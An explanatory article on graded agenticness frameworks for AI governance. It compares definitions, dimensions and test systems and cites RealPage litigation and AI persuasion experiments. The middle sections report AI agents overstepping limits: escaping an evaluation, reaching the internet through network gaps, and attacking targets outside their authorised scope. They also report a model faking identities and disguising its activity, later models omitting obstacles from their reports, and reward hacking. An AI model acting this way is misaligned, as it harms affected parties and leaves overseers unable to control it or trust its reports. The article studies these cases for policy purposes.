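# Graded Agenticness Frameworks for AI Policy and Governance

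## What it means to grade how agentic an AI system is

The term "AI agent" now usually means a computer system that takes a goal from someone, then works out and carries out the steps toward it with little further help. Systems vary widely in how well they fit that description, and agenticness is the degree to which they fit it. A graded framework is a definition that rates a system higher or lower on one or more dimensions of agenticness, whereas an ordinary definition sorts systems into agents and non-agents. Since 2023, several groups of researchers have proposed such frameworks for regulators and developers. Three stand out: one from an academic group led from Montreal, one from OpenAI, and one from a pair of researchers at Carnegie Mellon University and Google DeepMind.

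### Why regulators and developers want a definition

Governments buy AI systems as well as regulate them. CSIS's *Lost in Definition*, a 2026 brief from a Washington think tank, describes what can happen when a procurement office asks for "agentic capabilities" without defining the phrase. One vendor may deliver a relabelled chatbot and another a system with more freedom to act than the buyer realises, and both would meet the requirement. Vendors can raise the price of basic automation by calling it an agent, or help a powerful tool-using system escape scrutiny by calling it an assistant.

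Rule-makers need the word for another reason. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) argues that rules aimed only at technical components miss the institutions and surroundings in which an agent operates.

Anyone who accepts that argument and wants extra rules for agents needs to be able to identify which systems are agents. Courts face a similar task. A policy brief from the think tank interface argues that mapping who controls what in an agent would help judges decide whether a company took reasonable care, given what it could have prevented.

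For developers, the issue is mostly who is to blame when a system makes a mistake. *Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems*, a white paper by Shavit, Agarwal and colleagues that OpenAI published in December 2023, gives the example of a user outside Japan who tells an assistant to buy supplies for a Japanese cheesecake. The assistant buys an expensive plane ticket to Japan, and the user notices too late for a refund. The model's developer could have made the model more reliable, the company that built the assistant could have required approval for purchases, the user could have done the shopping himself, and the airline could have asked for a human's consent, so each can blame the others. Shavit and colleagues want all these parties to agree in advance on what each should do, and such an agreement needs some description of the systems it covers.

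### Why a yes-or-no definition is hard to draw

*Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) collects seven definitions of an agent from computer science. The oldest, Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's classic 1995 textbook definition, is too broad because it covers anything that perceives its environment through sensors and acts on it through effectors, including a thermostat.

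*Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (2026) gives a narrower test, under which a system is an agent if it receives a task in natural language and a language model determines, while the system runs, which actions to take, in what order and how many. The test is clear and fairly easy to apply, but it excludes most self-driving cars and does not distinguish a program that looks up a support ticket and drafts a reply from one that can move money.

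Companies do not agree on a definition either. CSIS compared the definitions that leading firms publish and found that autonomy is the only feature they all require, and that the firms disagree even about what counts as autonomous. IBM and OpenAI exclude chatbots, while McKinsey seems to include them, even a model that writes a sonnet. Singapore's government framework for agentic AI, published in January 2026, gives a working definition but acknowledges that no consensus exists, as Raji and Bashir (2026) point out in *Towards Agentic AI Governance*. The EU's AI Act does not use the term, which *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) describes as a deliberate choice, and the European Commission does not treat agents as a separate category.

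The properties that make an AI system agentic come in degrees, which is a harder problem than disagreement over terms. Shavit and colleagues see no clear line between "agents" and a system like GPT-4. According to *Mind The Gap* (2026), a definition that covers only the top two levels of an autonomy scale gives a de facto safe harbour to systems one level below, which already plan and carry out multi-step actions with tools. Lowering the threshold would cover those systems but create a new group just beneath it.

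*Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems* (Chan, Salganik and colleagues, 2023) uses the task of compiling a literature review to show what a grade of agenticness captures. A person using a search engine types the queries, picks results, reads the papers, follows up bibliographies, takes notes and edits the text. A more agentic system needs only the topic and searches the literature online without the person stepping in, as WebGPT, an OpenAI model that could browse the web, already did to some extent. The person hands over most of the decisions involved in the review. Chan and colleagues add that this user may also be unable to specify which papers are relevant. Someone who never saw the rejected papers has little chance of noticing a bad selection. Many intermediate products are possible between the search engine and this system, with no obvious point at which the tool becomes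 an agent.

Graded frameworks still need thresholds, because a law must eventually apply or not apply. Chan and colleagues raise the possibility of a threshold of agency above which society could bar a system from sectors such as energy, finance or criminal justice, but they give no value for it. Grading lets a regulator choose the property that matters for a given rule and set the threshold on that property. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel argue that without gradations, rules risk treating very different agents identically, which burdens harmless agents and leaves gaps in the regulation of dangerous ones.

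### The three frameworks

| Framework | Purpose | Definition in brief | Dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chan and colleagues, FAccT conference, June 2023 | Anticipating harms before they occur | The more of four characteristics a system has, especially in combination, the more agency it has | Underspecification; directness of impact; goal-directedness; long-term planning |
| Shavit and colleagues, OpenAI, December 2023 | Agreed safety practices and clear accountability | How far a system "can adaptably achieve complex goals in complex environments with limited direct supervision" | Goal complexity; environmental complexity; adaptability; independent execution |
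| Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, April 2025 | Profiles that help fit oversight to the kind of agent | Systems capable of "increasingly complex and impactful goal-directed action across multiple domains, with limited external control" | Autonomy; efficacy; goal complexity; generality |

The frameworks differ in content in large part because they have different purposes. Chan and colleagues wrote for researchers who study fairness and accountability in algorithms, and chose the word "agency" to counter the view that developers fully control what their systems do. They were concerned about harms that build up slowly or across a whole society, and about power concentrating in a few companies. Their four characteristics describe how a system comes to act in ways nobody specified.

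Shavit and colleagues focus more on dividing responsibilities among the model developer, the deployer who builds a product on the model, and the user, and they propose seven practices for these parties. They acknowledge in a footnote that many or all of these practices would also apply under other definitions of agenticness, so their own definition matters less than one might expect.

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel derived their dimensions from what the seven earlier definitions, including Shavit's, have in common. Theirs is the only one of the three frameworks with numbered levels, from 0 to 5 on each dimension. They keep the grades separate in an agentic profile, so a Waymo self-driving car can rank above ChatGPT-3.5 on autonomy and below it on generality.

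The frameworks also openly conflict over generality. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel make it one of four core properties, although they acknowledge that not every definition they surveyed mentions it. Shavit and colleagues call agenticness conceptually distinct from the generality of a system's capabilities, but their goal complexity dimension partly covers generality because it includes the range of goals a system can achieve. None of the three frameworks provides a tested way to measure its dimensions. Chan and colleagues call for metrics, and Kasirzadeh and Gabriel suggest several candidates but leave selecting and validating them to future work.

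### Principals and agents

Chan and colleagues take much of their intuition from principal-agent theory, a branch of economics about delegation. A principal is a person or organisation on whose behalf someone else, the agent, acts. For example, a shop owner (the principal) hires a manager (the agent) to avoid making every decision, so the owner sets a goal and leaves the method open. The manager then knows things the owner does not and may have different incentives, and most of what can go wrong in delegation follows from these two differences.

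Chan and colleagues treat humans as the principal and the algorithmic system as the agent. Three of their characteristics correspond to parts of this relationship: the agent acts on the principal's behalf (directness of impact), the goals may be far in the future (long-term planning), and the principal does not say how to reach them (underspecification). They find the fourth, goal-directedness, in Russell and Norvig's idea of a rational agent, which selects actions to maximise a performance measure.

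The analogy between an AI system and a manager mainly helps explain why a more capable system can be harder to control even when its code has no faults. Chan and colleagues insist that agency differs from bugs. Similarly, a manager who annoys every customer in pursuit of a sales target is still working toward the assigned goal. The analogy is less useful for identifying remedies, because an owner can dismiss or sue a manager, but a program has no job or money to lose.

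### What the grades leave out

A high grade implies nothing about whether a system has a mind. Chan and colleagues state that their paper does not concern consciousness or moral agency. Shavit and colleagues separate agenticness from consciousness and from moral patienthood, the status of a being whose interests count morally. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel are less explicit, saying only that their account does not require humanlike mental states. For example, a robot can cross a room without having the beliefs a person would have about the room.

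The two earlier frameworks keep responsibility with people. Some critics call AI agency a myth that hides the humans behind a system. Chan and colleagues share this worry but argue against ruling out machine agency, because people who do so will fail to notice when they are giving up their own. They compare the developer to an employer, whom a court can hold liable for negligent hiring when an employee causes harm. Shavit and colleagues want at least one human entity, meaning a person, company or other legal body, to be accountable for every uncompensated direct harm. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel list liability among the questions that governance still has to answer, and their grades do not transfer it to a machine.

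Fourie (2026), in *A three-dimensional typology of agency for advanced AI systems*, objects that a profile does not specify which type of agency a system has, legal or moral. The distinction matters because an entity's actions can have legal consequences even if it falls far short of moral agency. The objection is correct, but profiles were not designed to answer that question. A regulator can decide that a system needs continuous monitoring before anyone decides whether it could ever be a legal agent.

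### A minimum requirement plus a spectrum

Bent (2025), in *The Term ‘Agent’ Has Been Diluted Beyond Utility and Requires Redefinition*, combines the two approaches. A system must first have a measurable and lasting effect on its environment, pursue goals through multi-step planning, and keep a representation of its surroundings that persists between interactions. Systems that meet all three requirements are then graded on five dimensions, each with three levels. Simple chatbots and basic classifiers do not meet all three, so they are not graded.

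Bent's threshold would help researchers tell whether two papers about "agents" concern the same kind of thing, which is Bent's main concern. It is less useful for anticipating harm. Bent counts a standard robot vacuum cleaner as an agent, while many recommendation systems fall below the threshold, perhaps including some that influence what millions of people read. The tests also involve matters of degree, such as how "meaningfully" a system must alter its environment, so people must still decide how much is enough for a system to count as an agent.

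The CSIS brief raises a different challenge. It favours a relational view, in which agency arises from how technology, people and institutions fit together, so inspecting the system alone cannot reveal it. For example, a planning tool might change which staff officers feel free to question a recommendation, and none of the dimensions in the table would capture that. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel partly address this by letting a system's profile change with its tools and where it is used.

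### Four test systems

A search engine is only minimally agentic, and any framework that grades it high is mistaken. Factory robots are harder to grade. Chan and colleagues describe many of them as highly autonomous but without agency, because they work strictly within the factory and affect only the product they are making. Since their paper declines to define agency in a binary way, they presumably mean that these robots have a very low grade of agency. Bent, by contrast, assigns threshold agenticness to a robotic arm that picks parts from fixed locations. Factory robots are therefore a good test of whether a framework can distinguish the ability to operate without human involvement from the other properties that make a system agentic.

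The third system is an algorithm that sets rents for many homes. Chan and colleagues cite evidence that a single such algorithm might have contributed significantly to higher rents across the United States. Each price is a small decision, and few people would call the software an agent. If grades are supposed to track harm, they are most likely to fail in this case. Much depends on whether a landlord reviews each price or simply accepts it.

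The last is a coding agent with internet access and credentials, the passwords and keys that let it act inside other computer systems. Shavit and colleagues describe a basic version, which turns a user's instructions into code, runs the code, assesses the results and makes edits. Access to the outside world makes the risks much greater. Fourie recounts a report by the UK's AI Security Institute on a cybersecurity test of Anthropic's Mythos 5 model. The model researched the people who maintained a piece of software, created fake identities and tried to persuade one maintainer to approve malicious code. When challenged, it altered its earlier activity to make it look harmless. Without a connection or credentials, the same model could have written the code but not approached the maintainer, so a grade has to apply to the deployed system, including its tools and permissions, rather than to the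 model alone.

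## Underspecified goals

When a user tells a coding agent to fix a failing test, the agent works out which files to open, which commands to run and when to stop. Chan and colleagues call this underspecification, which they define as the degree to which a system can accomplish a goal that operators or designers provide "without a concrete specification of how the goal is to be accomplished". This emphasis on missing low-level instructions is one of two ways they see their work differing from earlier research on automated decision-making.

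The name is slightly misleading because it suggests a fault in the instructions, whereas the definition is a measure of the system. If someone asks a pocket calculator to sort out their taxes without saying how, the calculator still scores zero because it cannot do the job.

### Three other meanings

An underspecified goal is different from a vague one. "Make our website better" is vague because reasonable people could disagree about whether a system had achieved it. "Get the home page to load in under a second" is precise but leaves the method open. A system that can achieve the second goal unaided ranks high on underspecification, even though the goal is clear.

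A person can also state a goal precisely and get it wrong. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018), in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, describe a system that OpenAI trained on a boat-racing video game. OpenAI rewarded it for points, and it learned to circle the targets that earned points without finishing the race. Researchers call this behaviour reward hacking. A better goal would have fixed the problem and still left the system free to choose its own route.

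Machine-learning researchers already used "underspecified" in a different sense. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) calls a training process underspecified if it can produce many models that perform about equally well on held-out data, meaning examples from the same source as the training data but not used in training. The process has no basis for choosing between these models, so it returns an arbitrary one. Similarly, the equation *x + y = 10* has many solutions and gives no reason to prefer any of them.

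The particular model that training produces can matter a great deal later. D'Amour and colleagues trained models for computer vision, medical imaging, language processing and prediction from health records, varying only arbitrary choices such as the random seed, a number that fixes the random elements of training. In all four areas, the models did equally well on ordinary tests but differed on stress tests, which use specially designed inputs to probe behaviour.

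Chan and colleagues cite D'Amour's paper for their definition, but a system can be underspecified in one sense and not the other. In D'Amour's sense, training settles the open choice before anyone uses the model, and the finished model may have no freedom. A classifier that answers only "disease" or "no disease" can come from a badly underspecified training process and still rank near the bottom of Chan and colleagues' scale. An agent can be underspecified in both senses. For example, two coding agents that differ only in random seed could pass the same tests and then choose different methods on a customer's server.

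### Adaptability

Shavit and colleagues write that agentic systems act toward goals over an extended period "without their behavior having been specified in advance". This is close to Chan and colleagues' definition, but it is not one of Shavit's four dimensions. The nearest is adaptability, or how well a system reacts to novel or unexpected circumstances. In their example, a customer service program that follows fixed rules is less adaptable than a human representative, who can handle new kinds of requests.

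The two dimensions overlap but are not the same. A chess program has some freedom over means because it chooses moves that no programmer wrote down, but the rules of chess never change, and the program may not work outside them. A system that copes well with surprises, however, must have some freedom over means, because nobody can write detailed instructions for a situation that nobody expected.

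Adaptability can also prevent harm. A delivery robot that follows a fixed route will drive into a hole that opened overnight, while an adaptable one will go around it. Restricting a system to a specified method can therefore cause accidents as well as prevent them, so a regulator who treats every increase in adaptability as an increase in risk will sometimes be wrong.

### How freedom over means leads to harm

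When an instruction leaves the method open, more actions would count as success, and a more capable system can carry out more of them. The principal also cares about things the instruction does not mention, such as cost, the law or other people's property, but can rule out only the methods they think of. The system may therefore choose a method that satisfies the instruction but the principal would have rejected.

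Even a careful system runs into this problem if it makes enough choices. Suppose each choice independently has a 99% chance of being acceptable to the principal. The chance that all of them are acceptable is 0.99^10, or about 90%, for a task with ten choices, and 0.99^100, or about 37%, for a task with a hundred.

Shavit and colleagues' cheesecake example follows the same steps. The request mentions no budget, shop or country, and the assistant's power to buy things online extends to plane tickets. Each party could have specified something to rule out the ticket to Japan, but none of them had all the relevant knowledge:

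| Party | What it could have specified | What it was unlikely to know |
|---|---|---|
| Model developer | A general tendency to check before expensive or irreversible actions | This user's budget and location |
| Company that built the assistant | Approval for every purchase, a spending cap or a list of permitted shops | What this user would consider a reasonable purchase |
| User | A budget, local shops only, or no authority to buy at all | That the assistant might consider a flight |
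| Airline | A person's consent before any sale | That the customer wanted baking supplies |

Shavit and colleagues propose the approval rule, the airline's consent rule and the option of not delegating purchases. The other entries follow from what each party controls. The user knew the budget but could not easily enforce it. The company that built the assistant could enforce a budget but had to learn it from the user. All the entries limit what the assistant may do or require it to ask.

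The plane ticket could be seen as simple incompetence, since a ticket to Japan does not supply cream cheese. Shavit and colleagues partly treat it that way when they suggest that the developer could have made the system more reliable. A clearer example of an underspecified goal would be an assistant that has the right ingredients flown in from Tokyo overnight for $400. It does exactly what the user asked, but the user would have refused the purchase if consulted.

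### Why nobody can write a complete specification

Specifying goals in more detail can never fully solve the problem. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield explain why by comparing a reward function, the rule that scores an AI system's behaviour, to a contract with a human agent. A complete contract would set the agent's reward for every action in every possible state of the world, which would perfectly align the agent's incentives with the principal's aims. People can almost never write one because they cannot think of every circumstance, and working through the ones they can think of takes a lot of time and effort. Some conditions are also impossible to describe unambiguously or to prove to a court. Even an agreement to deliver 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday for $200 omits what happens if a hurricane destroys the crop or the peas are rotten. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield conclude that badly specified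 rewards are routine and largely unavoidable.

Strictly speaking, their argument is about stating what the principal wants, whereas underspecification is about the method of achieving it. The argument also applies to methods because a full list of acceptable ones would have to account for the same unforeseen circumstances.

Contracts between people work despite their gaps because law and custom fill them. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield borrow an example of a robot that learns to carry boxes across an empty room. When someone later puts a vase in its path, the robot ignores it because its reward depends only on boxes. A human worker whose contract mentions only boxes would walk around the vase, knowing that she might have to pay for the damage or lose her job. Telling the robot to minimise its impact does not solve the problem in general, because if the boxes contain equipment that trauma patients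 urgently need, delivering them quickly matters more than the vase.

The vase example is less convincing for current systems, which have learned from vast amounts of human writing and would presumably know that people dislike broken vases. OpenAI now explicitly asks its models for this kind of judgement in its Model Spec, the document that sets out how they should behave. According to the blogger thezvi's *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, the revised document discusses at length the need to follow both the letter and the spirit of instructions, and tells the model to seek clarification when needed. It also makes controlling side effects a principle that users can explicitly override. But a system can know what a principal would want and still not act on it.

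### Specifying permissions instead

A principal who cannot list every acceptable method can still limit what the system can do. A $50 spending cap blocks a plane ticket, overnight delivery from Tokyo and other expensive purchases without anyone having to foresee them. Shavit and colleagues include restricting an agent's possible actions and requiring approval among their seven practices. Contract theory also supports this approach, since the parties to an incomplete contract can decide in advance who has authority over whatever it leaves out. A provider's statement of intended purpose, which matters a great deal in EU law, is a weaker limit because it does not by itself prevent other uses.

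This reply is largely right, but narrowing an agent's permissions makes it less useful as well as less dangerous. A coding agent, for example, may need permission to delete files to do its job, and with that permission it can delete the wrong ones.

Permissions also need enforcing. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* describes an incident on 20 September 2026 in which an OpenAI research model exploited a gap in the network restrictions and reached a public chatbot from a training environment that was supposed to be offline. A monitoring system raised the alarm after 15 minutes, but training continued for about another two and a half hours. A permission stated only in the instructions is weaker still, because it depends on the system complying.

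### Agents that exceed their scope

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's agents broke out of a cybersecurity evaluation and gained access to Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI then built a test of whether a model goes beyond its authorised target when its task is difficult or impossible. According to *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's announcement of its September 2026 model, the older GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time without production safeguards, and GPT-6 Astra never did.

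The UK's AI Security Institute got a much worse result from the same model. Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns* reports that GPT-6 Astra completed an unsanctioned attack on the software supply chain in 29.2% of simulated runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's standard safeguards were off, and the model may have suspected that it was in a simulation. Still, a score of 0% on one test evidently does little to predict the result of another. OpenAI changed its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) to warn that an absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings.

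In some of the runs the Institute described, Astra reasoned that an action was outside its scope but went ahead because nobody had explicitly forbidden it. In other runs, the instructions closed this apparent gap in the specification by stating that anything not listed as in scope was off limits, but Astra attacked the simulated targets anyway. More detailed instructions would probably not have helped in those runs, but software that blocked the connection would have.

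On 28 September 2026 OpenAI shelved its next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, which was planned for release in October. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, quotes Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, as saying that the model "didn't quite meet the bar in terms of staying within scope and authorisation". It sometimes carried on without asking the user and used external tools when that could be unsafe. It was also less reliable in reporting what it had done. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch after safety tests* adds that the model had become less likely to give up before finishing a task, and that Jain said it was difficult to balance persistence with staying in scope. This is the most direct evidence that the ability to get around obstacles, which lets a model achieve underspecified goals, can come with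 a tendency to ignore limits. However, the evidence comes from one company's summary of its own tests, and OpenAI has not established the cause.

In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the blogger thezvi quotes OpenAI's finding that GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, performed similarly to GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but was more likely to leave known obstacles out of its reports. A principal who specifies a goal but not the method relies on those reports to learn which method the system chose.

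### Grading the four test systems

The factory robot ranks lowest. If engineers program every movement, it does not choose its method, however long it runs unattended. The search engine also ranks low because it chooses only how to order the results.

The rent-setting algorithm is harder to grade. Its designers give it an objective and data, and it may calculate each price in a way that nobody specified, which suggests a high grade. But it can only produce a number. Chan and colleagues' definition does not specify whether freedom in calculating counts as much as freedom in acting, so a medium grade seems reasonable. Either way, this dimension gives little warning of the harm. If the designers wrote out the full pricing formula, the grade would fall, but the same formula applied to thousands of homes could still raise rents.

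The coding agent ranks high because it chooses its own commands and tools and, if it has internet access, whom to contact. Tighter permissions would lower its grade by leaving it fewer methods to choose from.

### How to measure it

Chan and colleagues' definition suggests an experiment in which researchers could give a system the same tasks twice, once with step-by-step instructions and once with only the goal, and compare its success rates. A system that succeeds 90% of the time with instructions and 72% without them keeps 80% of its performance. Researchers should report the goal-only success rate beside this percentage, because a system that succeeds 5% of the time either way would score 100%.

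That experiment measures how freely the system chooses its means, but not whether it chooses well. D'Amour and colleagues describe a stress test that could help, in which researchers change one feature of an input and check whether the output changes as it should. For an agent, researchers could run a task with and without a vase in the way, or with a cheap and an expensive route to the same result, and count how often the agent breaks an unstated constraint.

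Tests of authorised scope measure whether a system stays within its limits, and compliance can improve while capability rises. International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Vetted Security Teams* reports that GPT-6 Cyber, a version of GPT-6 Astra for security research, exceeded its authorised scope in 0.07% of graded runs, against 5.51% for its predecessor. It also scored 48.5% on a test of exploiting software flaws, up from 32.1%. The figures are OpenAI's own, but if they hold up, a system graded high for underspecification does not necessarily break its limits often.

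## Directness of impact

Chan and colleagues define directness of impact as the degree to which a system's actions affect the world "without mediation or intervention by a human". A program that drafts an email therefore ranks below one that sends it, even if both write the same words. If a coding agent suggests a disastrous way to clean up a database but cannot run the command itself, an engineer can prevent the harm by declining to run it.

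Chan and colleagues' definition does not specify how to count direct actions or how to weight them. Any usable count has to weight actions by what they can do, because the raw share that take effect without human approval can be misleading. An agent that takes 200 actions and stops for approval before ten of them would score 95%, which greatly overstates its direct impact if those ten include every payment and deletion. If it instead asked about 190 trivial edits and made ten payments without approval, it would score only 5%, which is too low given what payments can do.

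They say that directness is the closest of their four characteristics to autonomy, but a system can have one without the other. They quote a robotics textbook that defines autonomy as the ability to operate for a long period without a human operator. A weather model can run unattended for a year and still have only indirect effects, because a forecaster reads its output before anyone acts on it. A separate dimension, limited supervision, covers how closely people watch a system while it works.

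A factory robot that welds a car door affects the world with nobody in between, so its impact is highly direct under the definition, even though Chan and colleagues deny that such robots have agency. The simplest solution is to accept the high grade and attribute the robot's limited agency to its low grades on other dimensions. But Chan and colleagues also point out that the robot's effects stay inside the factory, which suggests that they cared about how far a system's effects spread, and their definition does not measure this.

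### How the efficacy matrix works

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel try to measure directness of impact. Their closest dimension is efficacy, which combines a system's control over its environment with how much that environment matters to human life and well-being. They contrast a financial adviser that can only recommend trades with one that can execute trades worth millions of dollars.

Control has four levels. An observation-only system cannot change its surroundings. A constrained system can take only a few actions or weak ones, and its effects are usually local and temporary. A system with intermediate impact can make substantial, lasting changes, and one with comprehensive impact approaches full control.

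There are three kinds of environment. A simulated environment is a bounded space that operators can often reset, such as a computer game. In a mediated environment, the system affects the outside world only through people who interpret its output or act on it. In a physical environment, it handles tangible objects itself, and its operators cannot simply undo the results. Together these give a grade from E.0 to E.5:

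| Environment | Observation only | Constrained | Intermediate | Comprehensive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated | E.0 | E.1 | E.2 | E.3 |
| Mediated | E.0 | E.2 | E.3 | E.4 |
| Physical | E.0 | E.3 | E.4 | E.5 |

AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, gets E.1 because it can affect only the outcome of a game. A Waymo car gets E.4.

Outside the observation-only column, each grade in the matrix is the sum of two values: 1, 2 or 3 for constrained, intermediate or comprehensive impact, and 0, 1 or 2 for a simulated, mediated or physical environment. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel do not describe the matrix this way, but the sum reveals an assumption in the grading, that moving a system out of a simulation and into contact with people should raise its grade by exactly as much as moving it from constrained to intermediate control.

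They present the grades as rough guides for use before anyone knows what a system will do. The weights may need adjusting, and speed, scale and reversibility could become further dimensions. They suggest measuring control by empowerment, a quantity from 0 to 1 that captures how far an agent can influence its own future sensory inputs. A system that can act at all counts as constrained if it scores below 0.33 and comprehensive if it scores 0.67 or above. Empowerment suits a robot learning to move around a room, but it is a doubtful guide to harm. An assistant that emails a false accusation and can't see the replies gains little influence over its own inputs, whatever happens to the person it accused.

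### Whether systems graded E.3 are really equal

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel point out that a constrained agent in a physical environment and an intermediate one in a mediated environment are both rated E.3. They take this to show that the environment can amplify limited capabilities. A robot vacuum cleaner can knock over a lamp, while a program that suggests diagnoses to doctors throughout a hospital network can, if it has a blind spot, contribute to missed cancers in many patients, even though a doctor reads every suggestion.

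The equal grade has some justification, because a doctor may catch a bad suggestion, whereas nobody checks a machine's action before it hits an object. A syringe pump also counts as constrained because it has very few actions, even though one of them can kill. But that example also shows that a single cell can hold systems graded low for very different reasons, either because they can do few things or because the things they do are minor.

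The equivalence is reasonable as a first guess about how much attention a system deserves. It is not evidence that two systems are equally harmful, and it does not help in choosing safeguards. A syringe pump needs a hard limit on the dose, while a hospital that uses the diagnostic program needs to know how often doctors overrule it. A regulator would do better to record both halves of the grade ("constrained, physical") than only E.3.

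A program with comprehensive control over a simulated world also gets E.3, the same grade as the syringe pump and the diagnostic program, but its grade is harder to defend. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel themselves suggest that agents in fully contained environments may need only basic controls. If the containment holds, the program causes no harm outside the simulation, however much it controls inside. Multiplying the values instead of adding them would reflect this. The pump (1 × 2) and the diagnostic program (2 × 1) would still be equal, and every simulated system would score zero.

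### Software that acts on real accounts

Many current agents do not fit any of the three environments. For example, an agent might be able to move money between a company's bank accounts. This environment is not simulated, because the accounts are real and nobody can reset them. It is not mediated, because no person interprets the agent's output. It is also not physical as Kasirzadeh and Gabriel describe the term, because the agent touches no tangible object.

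As an example, they give Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 Anthropic model that could operate a computer, a grade of E.3 because it acts mainly through people but can also shape the world more directly by sending commands to other software. This treats direct action as an extra feature of a system that works through people, which doesn't fit an agent whose whole job is to issue such commands.

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel say environments differ in whether changes persist, whether anyone can reverse them, and how they affect others. On all three counts, a live bank account is closer to a factory floor than to a chat window. The best fix is probably to add a fourth environment for real digital systems that an agent can change without human involvement, with the same values as the physical one. An agent with intermediate control over bank accounts would then rise from E.3 to E.4. Chan and colleagues' definition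 doesn't need this change, because under it a transfer that nobody approves is direct whether or not it moves a physical object.

### Rent-setting software

RealPage sells software that gives landlords daily recommendations on what to charge, according to Fortune (2025). A person can accept or reject each price, so on a literal reading the software has little direct impact, but it may still favor some choices over others. National Mortgage Professional's *RealPage Settles With Justice Department In Software Steering Suit* describes features designed to limit price decreases and align pricing among competitors.

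Tenants and governments allege that landlords fed private data on rents and occupancy into RealPage's software and used its recommendations to charge more than a competitive market would have allowed. North Carolina's attorney general alleged that landlords used the software to price about a third of one- and two-bedroom apartments in the Charlotte, Raleigh and Durham areas, WSOC-TV reports.

The most concrete estimate of the harm comes from a settlement with tenants. According to International Business Times UK's *Paid Rent Between 2018 and 2025?*, the payments will take account of estimated overcharges of 2% to 13%, depending on the local market. That is $30 to $195 a month on a rent of $1,500. Even at 5%, tenants in 10,000 such apartments would pay an extra $9 million a year. But the percentages are used to divide up a settlement fund. The landlords deny wrongdoing and the court has not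 ruled on the allegations, so the estimates make large harm plausible without proving it.

The litigation is only partly over:

| Case | Position in October 2026 |
|---|---|
| US Justice Department against RealPage | The two sides settled in November 2025, with no damages and no admission of wrongdoing. A federal judge in North Carolina had approved the deal by 19 May 2026, when Dixon (2026), in *NC Judge OKs DOJ, RealPage Deal In Antitrust Suit*, reported it. |
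| States against RealPage in North Carolina | The federal court refused to dismiss the states' claims, as Perlman (2026), in *DOJ's RealPage Deal Doesn't End States' Antitrust Claims*, reported on 1 October. |
| Tenants against landlords and RealPage in Tennessee | On 15 October a federal judge gave final approval to settlements worth $359.9 million with 41 landlords and property managers. Claims against RealPage and the remaining defendants continue. |
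| Four states and Washington, D.C., in Tennessee | They may seek fines and court orders but not damages for residents, under a July ruling that Koenig (2026), in *AG Fines, Not Damages Allowed After RealPage Renter Deals*, describes. |

A further settlement in Tennessee is possible. The judge has kept state attorneys general out of the negotiations but will consider their objections to the terms, according to *Judge Rejects Updated AG Bid To Join RealPage Deal Talks* (Beck, 2026).

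The human decision does little to prevent this kind of harm, even if every landlord thinks carefully about every price. A landlord reviews one apartment at a time and cannot tell from a single price what the software is doing to rents across a city. Chan and colleagues call such harms systemic and delayed, and they note that systems making low-stakes decisions can cause them. Landlords also have no reason to reject a price that is slightly too high for the tenant's good, though they will catch one that is too low to be profitable or too high to find a tenant.

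Under the Justice Department's remedy, as ProPublica describes it, RealPage will stop offering software that bases its rent recommendations on competitively sensitive, nonpublic data from landlords. That change could reduce the harm considerably without changing how direct the software's impact is, because landlords would still receive recommendations and decide whether to follow them.

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's matrix does somewhat better. The software gets an E.3 because its environment is mediated and a lasting rise in rents would be an intermediate impact. But that grade depends on counting the combined effect of thousands of recommendations. Anyone who graded the software on a single apartment would call its impact constrained and give it an E.2.

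### Persuasion

Persuasion has an impact only through people's minds. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI Systems Out-Persuade Expert Humans*, ran four experiments covering 18,978 text conversations with 6,923 people. In the first three, participants rated a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, chatted with a persuader for a median of 14 minutes, and rated it again. Hackenburg and colleagues randomly assigned participants an AI or human persuader without telling them which. A control group chatted with an AI about something non-political.

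The human side was strong. The debaters had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, they chose the issues, and they did about eight hours of paid research. The AI models still beat every group:

| Human persuaders | Shift in opinion compared with control (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
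| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |

Letting the debaters practise against the AI did not clearly help them. The AI normally wrote 294 words per reply in under a second, while the debaters wrote 54 in about a minute and a half. When Hackenburg and colleagues held the AI to roughly human length and speed, it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37, and its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. This is a good argument for adding speed to the efficacy matrix, since the slower AI had the same environment and goal.

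In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. A conversation with the AI raised the average gift by 21.3 pence compared with the control group, and one with a professional canvasser raised it by 6.6 pence.

Most of the effect on opinions wore off. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after the policy conversations, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, too small to distinguish from zero. About four and a half months after the donation experiment, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new decision to give. The participants were also paid volunteers, and few people outside a study will spend 14 minutes reading political arguments from a stranger.

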